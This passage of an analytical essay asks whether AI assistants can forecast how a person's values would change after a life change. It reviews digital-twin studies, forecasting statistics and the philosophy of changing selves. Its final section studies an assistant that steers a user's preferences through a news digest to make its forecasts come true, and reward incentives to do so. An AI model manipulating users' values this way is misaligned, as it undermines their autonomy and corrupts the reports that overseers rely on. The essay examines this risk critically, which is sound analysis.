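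Forecasts are less accurate when a model has less information about the person. In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026) asked 301 young smokers to rate ten messages about quitting. Each smoker's digital twin used seven of their ratings to predict the other three. The best twins predicted the exact rating on a five-point scale between 45% and 49% of the time, depending on the question, compared with at most 39% for models without the person's earlier ratings.

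Personal data can therefore improve a forecast, though by very different amounts. But all four studies tested only how well people's present answers could be predicted. None compared a twin's forecast of what its human would value after moving abroad or having a child with what that person later valued.

### Forecasts that span a change

*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used ten years of one volunteer's private messages to simulate how the volunteer would reply to questions. Seven friends ranked the real replies first more often than those of any simulation, although five strangers often preferred the simulated ones. The questions were about everyday life and current opinions, so despite the long record, this study too tested predictions of present answers rather than future ones. Adding older messages made the simulation's replies more like the volunteer's own words,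 but messages more than about eight years old didn't help further. Guo and colleagues suggest that very old messages may introduce outdated patterns. Ana's old mail would have the same problem, since she wrote some of it when she had different priorities.

*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing forecasts of individuals over time. It uses data from Americans' Changing Lives, a study that surveyed the same people six times between 1986 and 2019. The researchers gave language models a person's answers from the earlier rounds and had them predict that person's answers in 2019, eight years after the previous round. Accuracy rose slowly with model size, whereas the researchers expect rapid improvement with size on most opinion surveys and behavioural experiments. The largest of the 35 models in this comparison had 70 billion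 parameters, so the result is better evidence of the trend than of what the best systems can do now.

This is a forecast of later answers, but not of answers after a particular life change. Some respondents presumably retired or lost a partner between 2011 and 2019, while others lived much as before. If 80 out of 100 people give the same answer in both years, a model that repeats everyone's old answer is right 80% of the time but wrong about every person whose answer changed. To learn anything about Ana, researchers would have to report accuracy separately for those people.

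Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*, modelled how 100 people changed over 15 rounds of a British household survey. They simulated each person with a separate set of model weights, which they updated after every round with the events in that person's life. They then compared the pattern of changes in the agents' answers between rounds with the pattern among the real respondents. With one of their three models, the mismatch (0 is a perfect match) was 0.389 for agents built from a fixed demographic profile and 0.333 for agents with a life history.

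The improvement is in predictions about the group, which can be accurate even when predictions about individuals are wrong. Suppose ten people out of 100 become less satisfied with their lives, but the model predicts a decline for ten others instead. It gets the number of declines exactly right but is wrong about 20 people. Wang and colleagues warn against using their agents for consequential decisions about individuals.

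Simulated people can also appear to change when nothing has happened to them. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compares real and simulated respondents who answer the same questions twice. When the real people were asked again after ten days, they moved to the other side of a scale's midpoint in 8.1% of cases. The simulated people did so in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases with several common methods on one model, and in 7.4% with a new method. If Ana's assistant simulated her once at home and once after two years abroad, some of the difference could be this kind of noise. Asking each simulation the same question several times would show how much of the difference is noise.

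Psychologists have trouble predicting how life events will change someone's personality. Oeltjen and Kandler (2026), in *Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events on Personality Trait Change*, call the effects found in earlier research unsystematic, tenuous and hard to replicate. They surveyed 623 people three times at two-year intervals, along with friends or others who knew them. Some events predicted changes in personality, but the effects varied with the person's age and gender, how long ago the event was, and how the person perceived it. In *Personality Development in Emerging Adulthood*, young people who had left home or finished school did not differ significantly in personality change from those who had not. But those who experienced leaving school more negatively gained less emotional stability than those who experienced it more positively.

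These results concern personality traits rather than values, so they are only indirect evidence about Ana. Still, they suggest that knowing she went abroad might not help a forecaster much in predicting how she would change. How she experienced the post could matter more, and nobody can ask her about that before she leaves.

Researchers do not seem to have published a test that compares a model's forecasts of what particular people would value after a specified life change with what those people later valued. It is therefore unknown how accurate the forecast by Ana's assistant is. The accuracy figures for predicting people's present answers probably overstate it, because the model would have to predict both how a person would change and how they would then answer.

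### How well people forecast for themselves

An imperfect forecast could still be useful if Ana's own would be worse. Research on affective forecasting, people's prediction of their own future feelings, gives some reason to think hers might be. In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked junior academics how happy they would be in the years after being given or denied a permanent post. They expected the decision to make a large difference, but former junior academics reported similar happiness whether they had been given the post or denied it. Gilbert and colleagues argue that people overlook how well they will come to terms with bad news.

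That comparison was between different people, but a smaller study followed the same people over time. In *Mispredicting Distress Following Romantic Breakup* (2008), Eastwick, Finkel and colleagues asked students in relationships to forecast how upset they would be if the relationship ended. For 26 of them it ended within the following months, and on average they were less distressed than they had predicted. Unlike in the studies of digital twins, the students recorded their forecasts in advance and then lived through the event. But the study measured distress rather than what they had come to value.

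People also seem to underestimate how much their values will change. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 people about their personalities, values and preferences. People of a given age expected to change less over the next ten years than people ten years older reported changing over the past ten. Faulty memory may explain some of the gap, since the older group had to recall what they used to be like. But if the effect is real, there is also some reason to doubt Ana's confidence that she would still want her present life in two years.

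Gilbert and colleagues then tested an alternative to imagination in *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009). Women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a man. Some saw his photograph and profile, from which they could imagine the date. Others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed a date with him, and their predictions were more accurate. Another experiment, in which students predicted how they would feel about a peer's evaluation of them, had the same result. Participants mistakenly believed that information about the event would help them more than someone else's reaction to it.

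These experiments support Dougherty and colleagues' claim that people can learn the value of an experience from others who have had it. An assistant that reports what returned aid workers felt may well help Ana more than imagining the heat and paperwork herself. But the experiments were small, with 25 people in the first and 88 in the second, and concerned brief events that didn't change anyone's values. They show that another person's report can be a more accurate guide than imagination, but they don't show that an assistant can predict how two years abroad would change someone who never wanted to leave.

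### What an accurate forecast can still get wrong

Suppose the assistant were known to be right 80% of the time, both about people who would come to prize the post and about people who would not. The chance that a positive forecast about Ana is correct could still differ from 80%, because it also depends on the base rate, the share of people like her who would come to prize the post. If that share is 20%, the results for 100 such people would be as follows.

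| | Would prize the post | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "yes" | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Forecast "no" | 4 | 64 | 68 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The assistant correctly identifies 16 (80%) of the 20 people who would prize the post, but it also wrongly forecasts that 16 (20%) of the other 80 would prize it. A positive forecast is therefore right only half the time. A negative forecast is right in 64 cases out of 68, or about 94%, so this assistant is much better at predicting what Ana would not come to value.

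The assistant's overall accuracy doesn't show how often its positive forecasts are right. It is right about 80 people in 100, but so is someone who says "no" to everybody, because only 20 in 100 would come to value the outcome. At that base rate, for nine out of ten positive forecasts to be right, the assistant would have to be about 97% accurate both for people who would come to value the outcome and for people who wouldn't.

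The problem gets worse if the assistant searches for lives that might suit her. Suppose it considers 100 lives, of which Ana would come to value five. With 80% accuracy, it picks four of those five, along with 19 of the other 95. Only four of its 23 suggestions, or about 17%, are right. Ana never asked about aid work, so the suggestion may well have come from such a search. To judge the suggestion, she would need to know how many other lives the assistant had considered.

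A forecast with even odds of being right can still be useful. It raises the estimated chance that Ana would come to value the job from 20% to 50%, which could be a good reason for her to talk to someone who has done it. It would be misleading only if the assistant told her "you would love it" without saying how often such forecasts are wrong.

### What a proper test would involve

To test forecasts like Ana's, researchers would have to record them before anybody's life changed. Each forecast should name a date, an outcome and a probability, such as a 50% chance that in two years this person will rank a second post above returning to her old job. "She will grow from it" is too vague, since almost any result could confirm it. The participants shouldn't see their forecasts, because a prediction can influence the preferences it describes.

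The researchers would then follow everyone who went, including those who came home early. They should ask the same questions before departure and at several points afterwards, because enthusiasm in the first month may not last. Each time, they should also repeat some questions a week or two later, to avoid mistaking inconsistent answers for a change in values. Park and colleagues' participants changed about a fifth of their survey answers within two weeks.

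The scoring should reward honest probabilities. One common method, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between each stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. In the example with 100 people, an assistant that states each "yes" and "no" with complete certainty scores 0.20, while giving everyone the base rate of 20% scores 0.16. But if the assistant says 50% where it would have said "yes" and 6% where it would have said "no", it scores about 0.12. Its forecasts contained useful information, but it did worse than the base rate when it stated them with certainty.

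The test would also need about 300 people who go abroad, if one in five of them comes to prize the post. That would give about 60 people who prize it, enough to estimate the assistant's success with that group to within ten percentage points. The sample would be far larger than the 12 pairs in the August 2026 study of patients, but smaller than those in the largest studies of digital twins.

Those who go also have to be compared with people who stay at home, since people's values change with age and circumstances wherever they live. But people who choose to go already differ from people who don't. Suppose that after two years 50% of aid workers prefer life abroad, against 10% of people who never applied. The post didn't cause the whole 40-point difference, because many of the aid workers preferred that life before they left. A forecaster could score well by noticing who was already keen,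 without predicting any change in values.

Researchers can reduce this problem by matching each person who goes with someone who stays and had similar values, work and family ties at the start. Matching corrects only for differences they have measured, so a lottery would be better. If an agency has 400 suitable applicants for 200 places and draws the names at random, the two halves should be alike on average, including in ways that nobody thought to ask about. If all the winners go, and two years later 50% of them prefer life abroad, against 30% of the losers, the post would account for about 20 percentage points.

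Even a lottery gives researchers evidence only about people who applied, and Ana has not applied. The closest evidence for someone like her would come from people who went abroad without having wanted to, such as employees whose companies transferred them or people who moved for a partner's job. If the forecasts were accurate for them too, the assistant would have better reason to apply the forecasts to Ana.

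## Whose verdict counts when values change

Suppose Ana now prefers her present life to the aid post, and the assistant correctly forecasts that she would prefer the post after two years abroad. Both preferences are sincerely hers, so better forecasting can't settle which one should guide the decision.

### The "as judged by themselves" test

One answer is the "as judged by themselves" test, which Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed for nudges in a 2008 book. A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that makes one option more likely without removing the others or making them much harder to choose, such as listing the healthy dishes first on a menu. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) compares this kind of help to a GPS, which chooses the route after the driver has chosen the destination. In one of his examples, a man with heart disease wants to take his medication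 but forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages, which he is very glad to get.

Pettigrew (2022) gives a fuller version of the test in *Nudging for changing selves*. On this reading, a nudge is legitimate if the person would approve of it afterwards, given plenty of time, all the relevant evidence and no errors of reasoning. She doesn't actually have to be asked. Ana might be glad that she took the post and still resent the assistant for manoeuvring her into it, because she wants to make her own choices, including the bad ones. Pettigrew therefore thinks the right question is whether she would be glad of the nudge as well as the choice.

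L. A. Paul and Sunstein himself raised the main objection in a 2019 paper. Pettigrew illustrates it by imagining that he has no children and prefers it that way, but the government nudges him into adopting. He bonds with the child and comes to prefer being a parent, so if asked, he says he is glad of the nudge. The nudge passes the test, but only because it changed the values he uses to judge it. Requiring ideal conditions doesn't solve the problem, since he approves of the nudge because he loves his child, not because he is confused or badly informed.

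Opposite choices can also both pass the test. Sunstein describes a patient who can't decide whether to have an operation. He has it if his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing, and refuses if the doctor stresses what he could lose by having it. He is equally content with either choice. Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude in *As Judged by Themselves* that the test gives no single answer for transformative experiences, because people might be happy either way. Ana is in this position too, since she would approve of staying if she stayed.

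The test still rules out any choice that people would dislike afterwards. Sunstein suggests deciding among the rest by looking directly at people's welfare, or at what well-informed people pick when they choose actively. Neither is much help to Ana, because well-informed people who choose aid work mostly wanted to do it, and comparing her welfare in two such different lives requires the common scale that forecasters lack.

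### Being glad afterwards

People often make decisions partly by predicting what they will later approve of, and this can be sensible. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes choosing one evening between working on a paper and going to a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should.

Harman then imagines a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a child now. The girl knows she would love the child and be glad he existed, so by the same reasoning, it seems she should go ahead. Harman thinks going ahead would clearly be a mistake, since the girl's life will go much better if she waits.

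Harman doesn't think the mother's judgement would be warped by love. The mother could admit that things would have been better if she had waited, and still reasonably not wish her child away. The mistake is to conclude from this later preference that she should have had it earlier. That conclusion relies on a principle Harman calls Reflection for Desires, which holds that if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and you won't be in a worse position to judge by then, you should have that preference now.

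A similar principle for beliefs is more plausible, because beliefs are supposed to be true, and the truth about a given matter doesn't change between now and then. But which preferences are reasonable depends partly on whom you love and what kind of person you have become. The fourteen-year-old has no child to love yet, so she doesn't have the mother's reason.

If the girl waits, she will probably have a different child in her twenties and be glad of that instead. Harman also denies that both choices are reasonable just because the girl can't end up regretting either. Having a child at fourteen would still be unreasonable, however glad the girl would be.

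Ana's case is closer to another of Harman's examples, about joining the army reserves in peacetime. The recruit currently likes challenging authority and doesn't mind being a bit lazy. Service would make the recruit tougher and more respectful of authority, and the recruit would come to value those changes. Harman grants that this can look like a good reason to join, but argues that this reasoning involves the same mistake.

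She still thinks that if you would be glad you did something, that is usually evidence that you should do it, because you would be glad for the same reason that makes it the better choice. The evidence loses its force if your approval would be unreasonable, based on misleading information, or the result of attachment to someone or of being unable to identify with the person you would otherwise have been.

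Ana therefore needs to know why she would approve. She may already value varied, useful work without realising that the post offers it, in which case her later approval is evidence that the post is good by her present standards. But if she would approve mainly because she could no longer imagine being the woman who stayed, her approval is much weaker evidence. The assistant could look for this difference in how returned aid workers explain their preferences, as well as counting how many are glad they went.

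Ana also cannot simply choose whatever she would be gladdest to have done. In a footnote, Harman describes a mother of four who can barely support her family. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If the mother has the child, she will find the thought of his not existing unbearable, whereas if she doesn't, she will be mildly glad to have been sensible. Love produces stronger feelings than prudence does, so she would be gladder about the worse choice.

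### Why asking both before and after still fails

An obvious fix is to require the person's approval both before and after the nudge. Pettigrew would refuse beforehand to be nudged into adopting, so nudging him to adopt would now fail the test, as would any attempt to nudge Ana into going abroad.

However, this version allows some nudges that it should rule out. Pettigrew's counterexample, Unhappy Parent, is based on a kind of case that the philosopher Krister Bykvist had discussed. In it, someone without children values the two lives as follows.

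| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 120 | 128 |
| Later, if he adopts | 8 | 12 |
| Later, if he doesn't adopt | 120 | 128 |

He now prefers being a parent, and he will still prefer it after adopting. If he doesn't adopt, he will slightly regret it. A nudge towards adoption therefore fits his preferences both before and after. But it would take him from a life he values at 120 to one he values at 12, and avoiding that seems worth a slight regret.

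Harman considers the principle that you should do something if you would reasonably be glad to have done it and would reasonably regret not doing it, and she leaves open whether it is true. None of her cases counts against it, but Unhappy Parent seems to, if the man's preferences are reasonable.

Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, shows how two natural ideas about a good life conflict when a person's values depend on which life she leads. One is that a life is good for you if you would feel positively about it while living it. The other is that a life is better for you than an alternative if you would prefer it whichever of the two you lived. In his example, a woman who leads life A rates it at 0, which is neutral, and life B at −2. If she leads life B, she rates it at 6 and life A at 8. She prefers A in both cases, but B is the only life she would feel positively about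 while living it. Bykvist concludes that preferences between two lives don't settle which is better for a person, because how she would feel about a life she never led is irrelevant.

*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) gives an example that makes this easier to accept. A laboratory cafeteria offers two menus, each with a dessert and a pill that changes your tastes. The first menu has lemon sorbet and a pill that makes you love sorbet, but love chocolate ice cream even more. The second has chocolate ice cream and a pill that makes you hate both desserts, but sorbet slightly more. You will prefer chocolate ice cream whichever menu you pick, but you should obviously pick the sorbet, because you will love it.

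This is a problem for the forecast Ana's assistant made. The assistant predicts that she would rank the post above her old life. That ranking compares the two lives as she would see them after going. Ana needs instead to compare how much she would value the post if she took it with how much she would value her life at home if she stayed. The forecast would be true even if she were miserable abroad, as long as she thought she would be slightly more miserable at home.

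### Pettigrew's weighted average

Pettigrew keeps the requirement of approval at both times but changes what the approval is based on. He thinks of a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, in which the present self is in charge for now and decides for all of them, rather like a chief executive.

Each self has its own local utility for an outcome, which is how much the person values that outcome at that time. The outcome's global utility is a weighted average of these local utilities across the person's life. With one present and one later self, and w as the present self's share of the weight, the formula is:

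Global utility of an outcome = w × present local utility + (1 − w) × later local utility

The later local utility is the one the person would have if that outcome came about. Pettigrew applies the formula to the earlier adoption example, which he calls Happy Parent, using these numbers.

| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 12 | 8 |
| Later, if he adopts | 4 | 128 |
| Later, if he doesn't adopt | 12 | 8 |

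Suppose he gives his present self three times as much weight as his later self, so w is 3/4. Adopting has a global utility of 3/4 × 8 + 1/4 × 128 = 38. Remaining child-free has a global utility of 12, whatever the weights, because he values that life at 12 throughout. So adopting scores higher, although he currently prefers to remain child-free. The calculation leaves out the 4 he would give the child-free life if he were a parent, because he wouldn't be living that life.

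In Unhappy Parent, the same weights give adopting a score of 3/4 × 128 + 1/4 × 12 = 99, against 120 for remaining child-free, so the nudge toward adopting is not justified, which is the right result.

The nudge must also have the higher global utility afterwards, when the person will probably give more weight to the self he has become. If the parent in Happy Parent then gives his new self three quarters of the weight, adopting scores 1/4 × 8 + 3/4 × 128 = 98, still well above 12.

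The later check can change the result. Suppose the man in Unhappy Parent gives his present self 95% of the weight. Beforehand, adopting scores 0.95 × 128 + 0.05 × 12 = 122.2, which just beats 120. But if he later gives three quarters of the weight to himself as a parent, adopting scores only 1/4 × 128 + 3/4 × 12 = 41, so the nudge fails the later check.

Pettigrew concludes that the government could legitimately nudge the person in Happy Parent to adopt, even though he doesn't now want to. The calculation supports a narrower claim, that adopting would be rational for someone with those values and weights. It doesn't show that anyone else may steer him towards adopting.

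### How much depends on the numbers

Pettigrew chose his numbers to make the idea clear, and they are far apart (128 is sixteen times 8). A real forecast would be much less certain, so it matters how much the numbers can vary before the answer changes.

If the present self gets three quarters of the weight in Happy Parent, adopting beats the alternative, which is worth 12, only if the later self values being a parent at more than 24. At exactly 24 the two options tie, because 3/4 × 8 + 1/4 × 24 = 12. If the later value stays at 128, adopting loses only when the present self has more than about 97% of the weight. The following table shows how the two thresholds are linked.

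| Present self's weight | Later value needed for adopting to win |
|---|---|
| 50% | more than 16 |
| 75% | more than 24 |
| 90% | more than 48 |
| 95% | more than 88 |
| 99% | more than 408 |

A forecaster could overestimate the later value in Happy Parent by a factor of five and still get the right answer using Pettigrew's weights.

Ana's case is much closer. Suppose, as before, that she values staying at 60 and the post at 50, and that if she went she would come to value the post at 85. If her present self has 75% of the weight, going scores 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 85 = 58.75, so she should stay. If her present self has 70% of the weight, going scores 60.5, so she should go. She should also go if the weight stays at 75% but she would come to value the post at 95. An assistant that could only place the later value between 75 and 95 couldn't tell her which choice the calculation favours, even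 if it were certain that she would come to prefer the post.

The forecaster may also be unsure whether the person's values will change at all. Suppose the man in Happy Parent might come to value being a parent at 128, or might go on valuing it at 8. Expected utility theory averages the two values, weighted by their probabilities. At Pettigrew's weights, that average has to exceed 24, so the chance of the change only has to be just over 13%. If he would come to value being a parent at only 40, the chance has to be more than 50%.

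A mistake about strength can therefore matter as much as a mistake about probability, and it is easy to make. An assistant that judges how much people value their new lives by how passionately they write about them will tend to give high numbers to the sort of attachment that Harman's mother of four would feel. The averaging also assumes that the person is neutral about risk, a simplification that Pettigrew acknowledges in his book. Someone wary of risk might want much better odds than 13% before adopting a child.

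Even when the assistant can't give Ana an answer, it can tell her what the answer depends on. With the numbers above, going is the better choice only if she gives the woman she would become more than about 29% of the weight. She may find it easier to think about how much weight to give than about whether she "would love it".

### Where the weights come from

Pettigrew thinks people have some obligations in setting their weights. The present self is deciding for the whole person, so it should normally give some weight to every other self, except one whose values are morally abhorrent. A past self that made sacrifices may deserve extra weight, and so may a future self that the decision will especially affect. Beyond this, people have a lot of freedom. Ana is allowed, but not required, to give little weight to the aid worker she would become because that woman's outlook seems alien to her.

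To apply the test, someone other than Ana would have to find out her weights. Pettigrew suggests using what people say about their future selves, the choices they have made, and similar evidence about others. If people generally give less weight to selves they don't identify with, and Ana says she doesn't recognise herself in the aid worker, she probably gives that self very little weight. Pettigrew points out that people designing ordinary nudges need this information too. Whether the government may nudge someone to pay £200 a month into a pension instead of £140 depends partly on how much she cares about her retired self.

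That evidence might show that Ana gives her present self a high weight, but it is unlikely to distinguish 70% from 75%, and her decision could depend on that difference. Estimating that weight would also add a second forecast to the first, and the studies of digital twins give little reason to expect such precision.

The assistant might also think Ana's weights are irrational, for example if she gives her later self only 2%. Pettigrew argues that the nudger should nearly always use the person's own view of what is rational. The exception is a view based on misleading evidence, which the person would give up if they knew the arguments. If Ana has thought about it and still cares very little about her later self, a calculation with more balanced weights would not represent her judgement.

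Often, though, people have never set any weights. Ana has probably never considered how much say her possible future self should have, so Pettigrew asks what she would decide if she did. He thinks the nudge can be legitimate if there is strong evidence that, both before and after it, she would choose weights that favour it. He rejects the nudge if she would choose weights that count against it, or if there is no fact about what she would choose, because it would let the government shape what its citizens want.

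The evidence about what Ana would decide would almost certainly be statistical, such as how people with similar backgrounds set their weights after thinking about it. Some would object that this treats her as a product of her characteristics instead of a free person. Pettigrew replies that we can predict that someone will choose an hour of pleasure over an hour of pain without denying that she is free to choose otherwise. That is a fair defence of prediction, but nearly everybody would make the same choice in his example. People probably differ far more over how much they owe to a future self with unfamiliar values.

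Governments can't easily discuss this with every citizen, but Ana's assistant can ask her. An answer like "I wouldn't give up my job for someone I can't recognise" may be enough, without a percentage. If she says she doesn't know, the assistant has no settled weight to discover, and any figure it used would be its own choice.

Even after Ana has thought about it, Pettigrew's theory may give her little guidance. Burri (2022), in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, points out that the strictly rational part of the theory requires only that the weights Ana gives her different selves add up to one. She could therefore justify staying by giving her present self 80% of the weight, or justify going by giving it 60%.

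Pettigrew suggests it is reasonable to give more weight to selves that are psychologically closer to the present one. Burri tests this on two people planning their pensions. Fernando wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity, but knows that once he retires he will prefer to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Fernanda wants the portraits now and will later prefer the charity. If closeness alone determines the weights, both should follow their present values, so Fernanda should choose the portraits. Burri thinks it is at least reasonable to give Fernanda's later self more weight because her later values are morally better.

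Someone could say the same about Ana if aid work would make her care more about strangers and less about her career. But this would be a moral judgement about her two sets of values, and a forecast of what she will prefer can't show which set is better.

### Doing without weights

Some philosophers avoid the weighting problem by relying on only one set of values. The table below compares their views with the others, using the same numbers as before. Where a view requires weights, the present self gets three quarters of the weight.

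| What decides | Happy Parent | Unhappy Parent | Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval afterwards | Adopt | Adopt | Go |
| Present values | Don't adopt | Adopt | Stay |
| Weighted average | Adopt | Don't adopt | Stay, narrowly |
| Value of each life to the person living it | Adopt | Don't adopt | Go |

The last row follows Bykvist (2006), who argues in *Prudence for Changing Selves* that a life should be judged by how you feel about it while you are leading it. Ana would value the post at 85 while living abroad and her present life at 60 if she stayed, so prudence favours going. This approach gives the right answer in Unhappy Parent without weights. However, Bykvist's 2007 model sets aside conflicts between earlier and later selves by assuming that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each possible life, whereas Ana would begin the post with one set of values and finish it with another.

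Bykvist's view also gives no weight to Ana's present reluctance, which leaves it open to objection in more extreme cases. If a drug would make her value a life of sitting in an empty room at 1,000, and only the value of a life to the person living it matters, she should take the drug. Pettigrew's average doesn't clearly avoid this result. Even if she now values that life at 0, her drugged self needs only a little over 6% of the weight for the average to favor taking the drug. Pettigrew would allow her to give that self less weight, but he wouldn't clearly require it, because the self's values aren't abhorrent. Bykvist can answer that he counts only desires that are rational, autonomous and authentic, which may rule out those produced by the drug. But then Ana needs to know whether the values she would acquire abroad meet those conditions, as well as how strong they would be.

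The opposite view is that only Ana's present values matter. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, describes philosophers who hold that only a person's current desires are fundamental sources of reasons. On this view, Ana's later preference gives her a reason to go only if she cares about it now. That fits her reply that she would probably love the post and still doesn't want it. Derek Parfit objected that theories that base reasons on desires can't explain why our future reasons should matter to us now. Shemmer thinks Parfit was partly right, because future reasons sometimes carry authority in a present decision.

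A present-self view can accommodate much of this, because most people already care about their later selves. The harder case is a person who doesn't. On the numbers in Unhappy Parent, the man's present values favor adopting, although he will later value the life he ends up with at 12.

Bykvist observes that some desires depend on their own persistence. A man may want to be married only if he would still want it once he was married, so he might change his mind if he knew that he wouldn't. Other desires express ideals and don't depend on persisting. Someone whose ideal is honesty wants to be honest in ten years' time even if she will have stopped caring about it by then.

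Ana's wish to stay could be of either kind. She may want to stay because she likes her life and assumes she will always like it best. If so, an accurate forecast gives her a reason to reconsider based on her present values, and she doesn't have to decide how much her later self should count. But if she wants to stay because she has promised to look after her father, a forecast that she would stop caring about the promise gives her no such reason and might make her more determined to stay.

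## When the assistant changes the preferences it predicts

Suppose Ana's assistant puts together a news digest for her every morning. It forecasts that within two years she will want to do aid work, so it starts including articles by aid workers, which it expects her to like. She reads a few, begins to follow one of the writers, and eighteen months later asks about job openings. The forecast has come true, but Ana might never have asked if the assistant hadn't acted on it.

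The assistant originally forecast that if Ana took the post, she would come to prize it. Persuading her to go wouldn't make that conditional forecast true, although the assistant could help it along once she was there, for example by writing to her every evening about how much good she was doing. The unconditional forecast that she will want this life in two years is easier to fulfil, because anything that gets her to go makes it more likely to come true.

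### Gaining accuracy by steering

Acting on forecasts can make a forecaster look better than it is. Suppose 20 out of 100 people like Ana would come to want aid work unprompted, and the digest raises this number to 60. If the assistant predicts "yes" for all 100 and sends them the digest, it is right about 60 of them. Without the digest, the same predictions would be right for only 20. The extra 40 correct predictions come from the digest's effect on people, not from better forecasting. A proper test would hide the forecasts from participants, but that doesn't solve this problem if the assistant can still act on them.

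A system trained for accuracy can improve by modelling people better or by changing them to fit its model. In *Predicting and Preferring*, Sharadin draws on results from machine learning to argue that using AI to predict the treatment preferences of incapacitated patients faces a special moral problem. He thinks machine learning researchers owe us assurance about this problem before experiments go ahead. Nobody can influence the preferences of an unconscious patient, but if she had used the predictor for years while healthy, it could have shaped the preferences her doctors later use it to predict.

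Research on performative prediction studies forecasts that affect what they forecast. Nora Ammann explains some of its main ideas in *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*. In ex-ante optimisation, a predictor learns from past data about a population that it doesn't affect. In ex-post optimisation, it also steers the population towards what it predicts. A firm's performative power is its ability to change the people who use its system.

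Ammann expects steering to make people's values simpler, because simple values are easier to predict. An assistant that has to guess what its user wants for dinner could improve its record by narrowing her tastes until she always asks for a burger and fries. A commenter on the essay objects that influence needn't have this effect, since clickbait may get a click now and make the user less predictable later. Ammann agrees that the pressure towards predictability also depends on the commercial setting in which firms use these systems.

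The same commenter distinguishes accidental influence from influence that training rewards. A recommender that picks whatever a user is most likely to click next may narrow her tastes as a side effect. If its developers train it to maximise her engagement over several months, it can score better by changing her tastes, so training will tend to produce a system that changes them. This could happen even if the developers wanted only what was good for her, because nobody knows how to specify which changes in a person's values the system is allowed to cause.

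### Influence and the do-nothing baseline

Carroll and colleagues model this problem by extending the Markov decision process, a standard model of choices made in sequence. In the standard version, the system takes an action a when the world is in state s, and the world moves to a new state s′ with some probability. A fixed reward function R scores each step. The system looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that gives the highest expected total reward.

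The extension adds θ, which stands for everything about the person that affects how she evaluates things, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R<sub>θ</sub>. The system's action can now change both the world and the person, so the model gives the probability of each new pair (s′, θ′) given s, θ and a.

In Ana's case, s includes her job and her lease, and θ is either her present values or the values she would have after working abroad. The assistant's possible actions include mentioning the post, sending an application and doing nothing. One reward function gives the year abroad a low score and the other gives it a high score. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

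They define influence by comparison with a policy of always doing nothing. Ana's values could still change under this policy, since she has friends and a job and is getting older. The baseline is a set of paths her values could take, each with a probability. A policy influences her if it changes those probabilities. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that does best by that objective influences her.

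This definition is very broad. Because θ includes beliefs, the assistant influences Ana if it truthfully tells her the post is safe and she becomes keener on it. Teaching and therapy also count as influence, so whether a system influences someone doesn't settle whether it has wronged her.

The baseline is also hard to observe, because people give different answers at different times even when no AI is involved. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, in sessions spread over at most two weeks. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answer to the same case about 6% to 20% of the time on average, and were less consistent on cases with more trade-offs. Some seemed to simplify how they decided, while others seemed erratic. If Ana says in March that she would never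 move and in April that she might, those two answers don't show whether the assistant changed her mind.

### How the planning horizon changes the incentive

Whether influence pays can depend on the horizon, the number of steps over which a system adds up its reward. In the earlier example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, the first exposure scores −100 and each later one +100, so the total after H exposures is:

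−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

If doing nothing scores 0, a system that plans one step ahead leaves Bob alone, but one that plans more than two steps ahead scores highest by converting him, because his initial objection counts in full but only once. Over ten steps, converting him scores 800.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of values and a one-way change between them. When the average reward per step can be higher after the change than without it, a system that adds up the person's reactions as they occur has an incentive to cause the change if its horizon is long enough. This is because a small, lasting gain in reward eventually outweighs any one-off loss.

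Shortening a system's horizon stops it from carrying out or profiting from slow plans, but encourages other kinds of influence by leaving long-term costs out of account. A recommender that optimizes only for the next step will show clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

### Eight objectives applied to Ana

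Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI system could have when a person's values can change. The objectives differ mainly in which of the person's values they use to score each step. We can apply them to Ana by treating her earlier numbers as values per year. She now values a year at home at 60 and a year abroad at 50, but after a year away she would value home at 40 and abroad at 85. The assistant plans for two years, and if it does nothing, she stays at home and her values don't change.

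| Objective | Which values score each year | Going | Staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The values she has that year | 50 + 85 = 135 | 60 + 60 = 120 |
| Final reward | The values she ends up with | 85 + 85 = 170 | 60 + 60 = 120 |
| Initial reward | Her present values | 50 + 50 = 100 | 60 + 60 = 120 |
| Natural shifts reward | The values she would have had without the assistant | 50 + 50 = 100 | 60 + 60 = 120 |
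| Constrained real-time reward | The values she has that year, provided the assistant doesn't influence them | Ruled out | 60 + 60 = 120 |
| Myopic reward | Her current values, for the next year only | 50 | 60 |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer treats as correct | 100 or 170 | 120 or 80 |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | Ruled out | Allowed |

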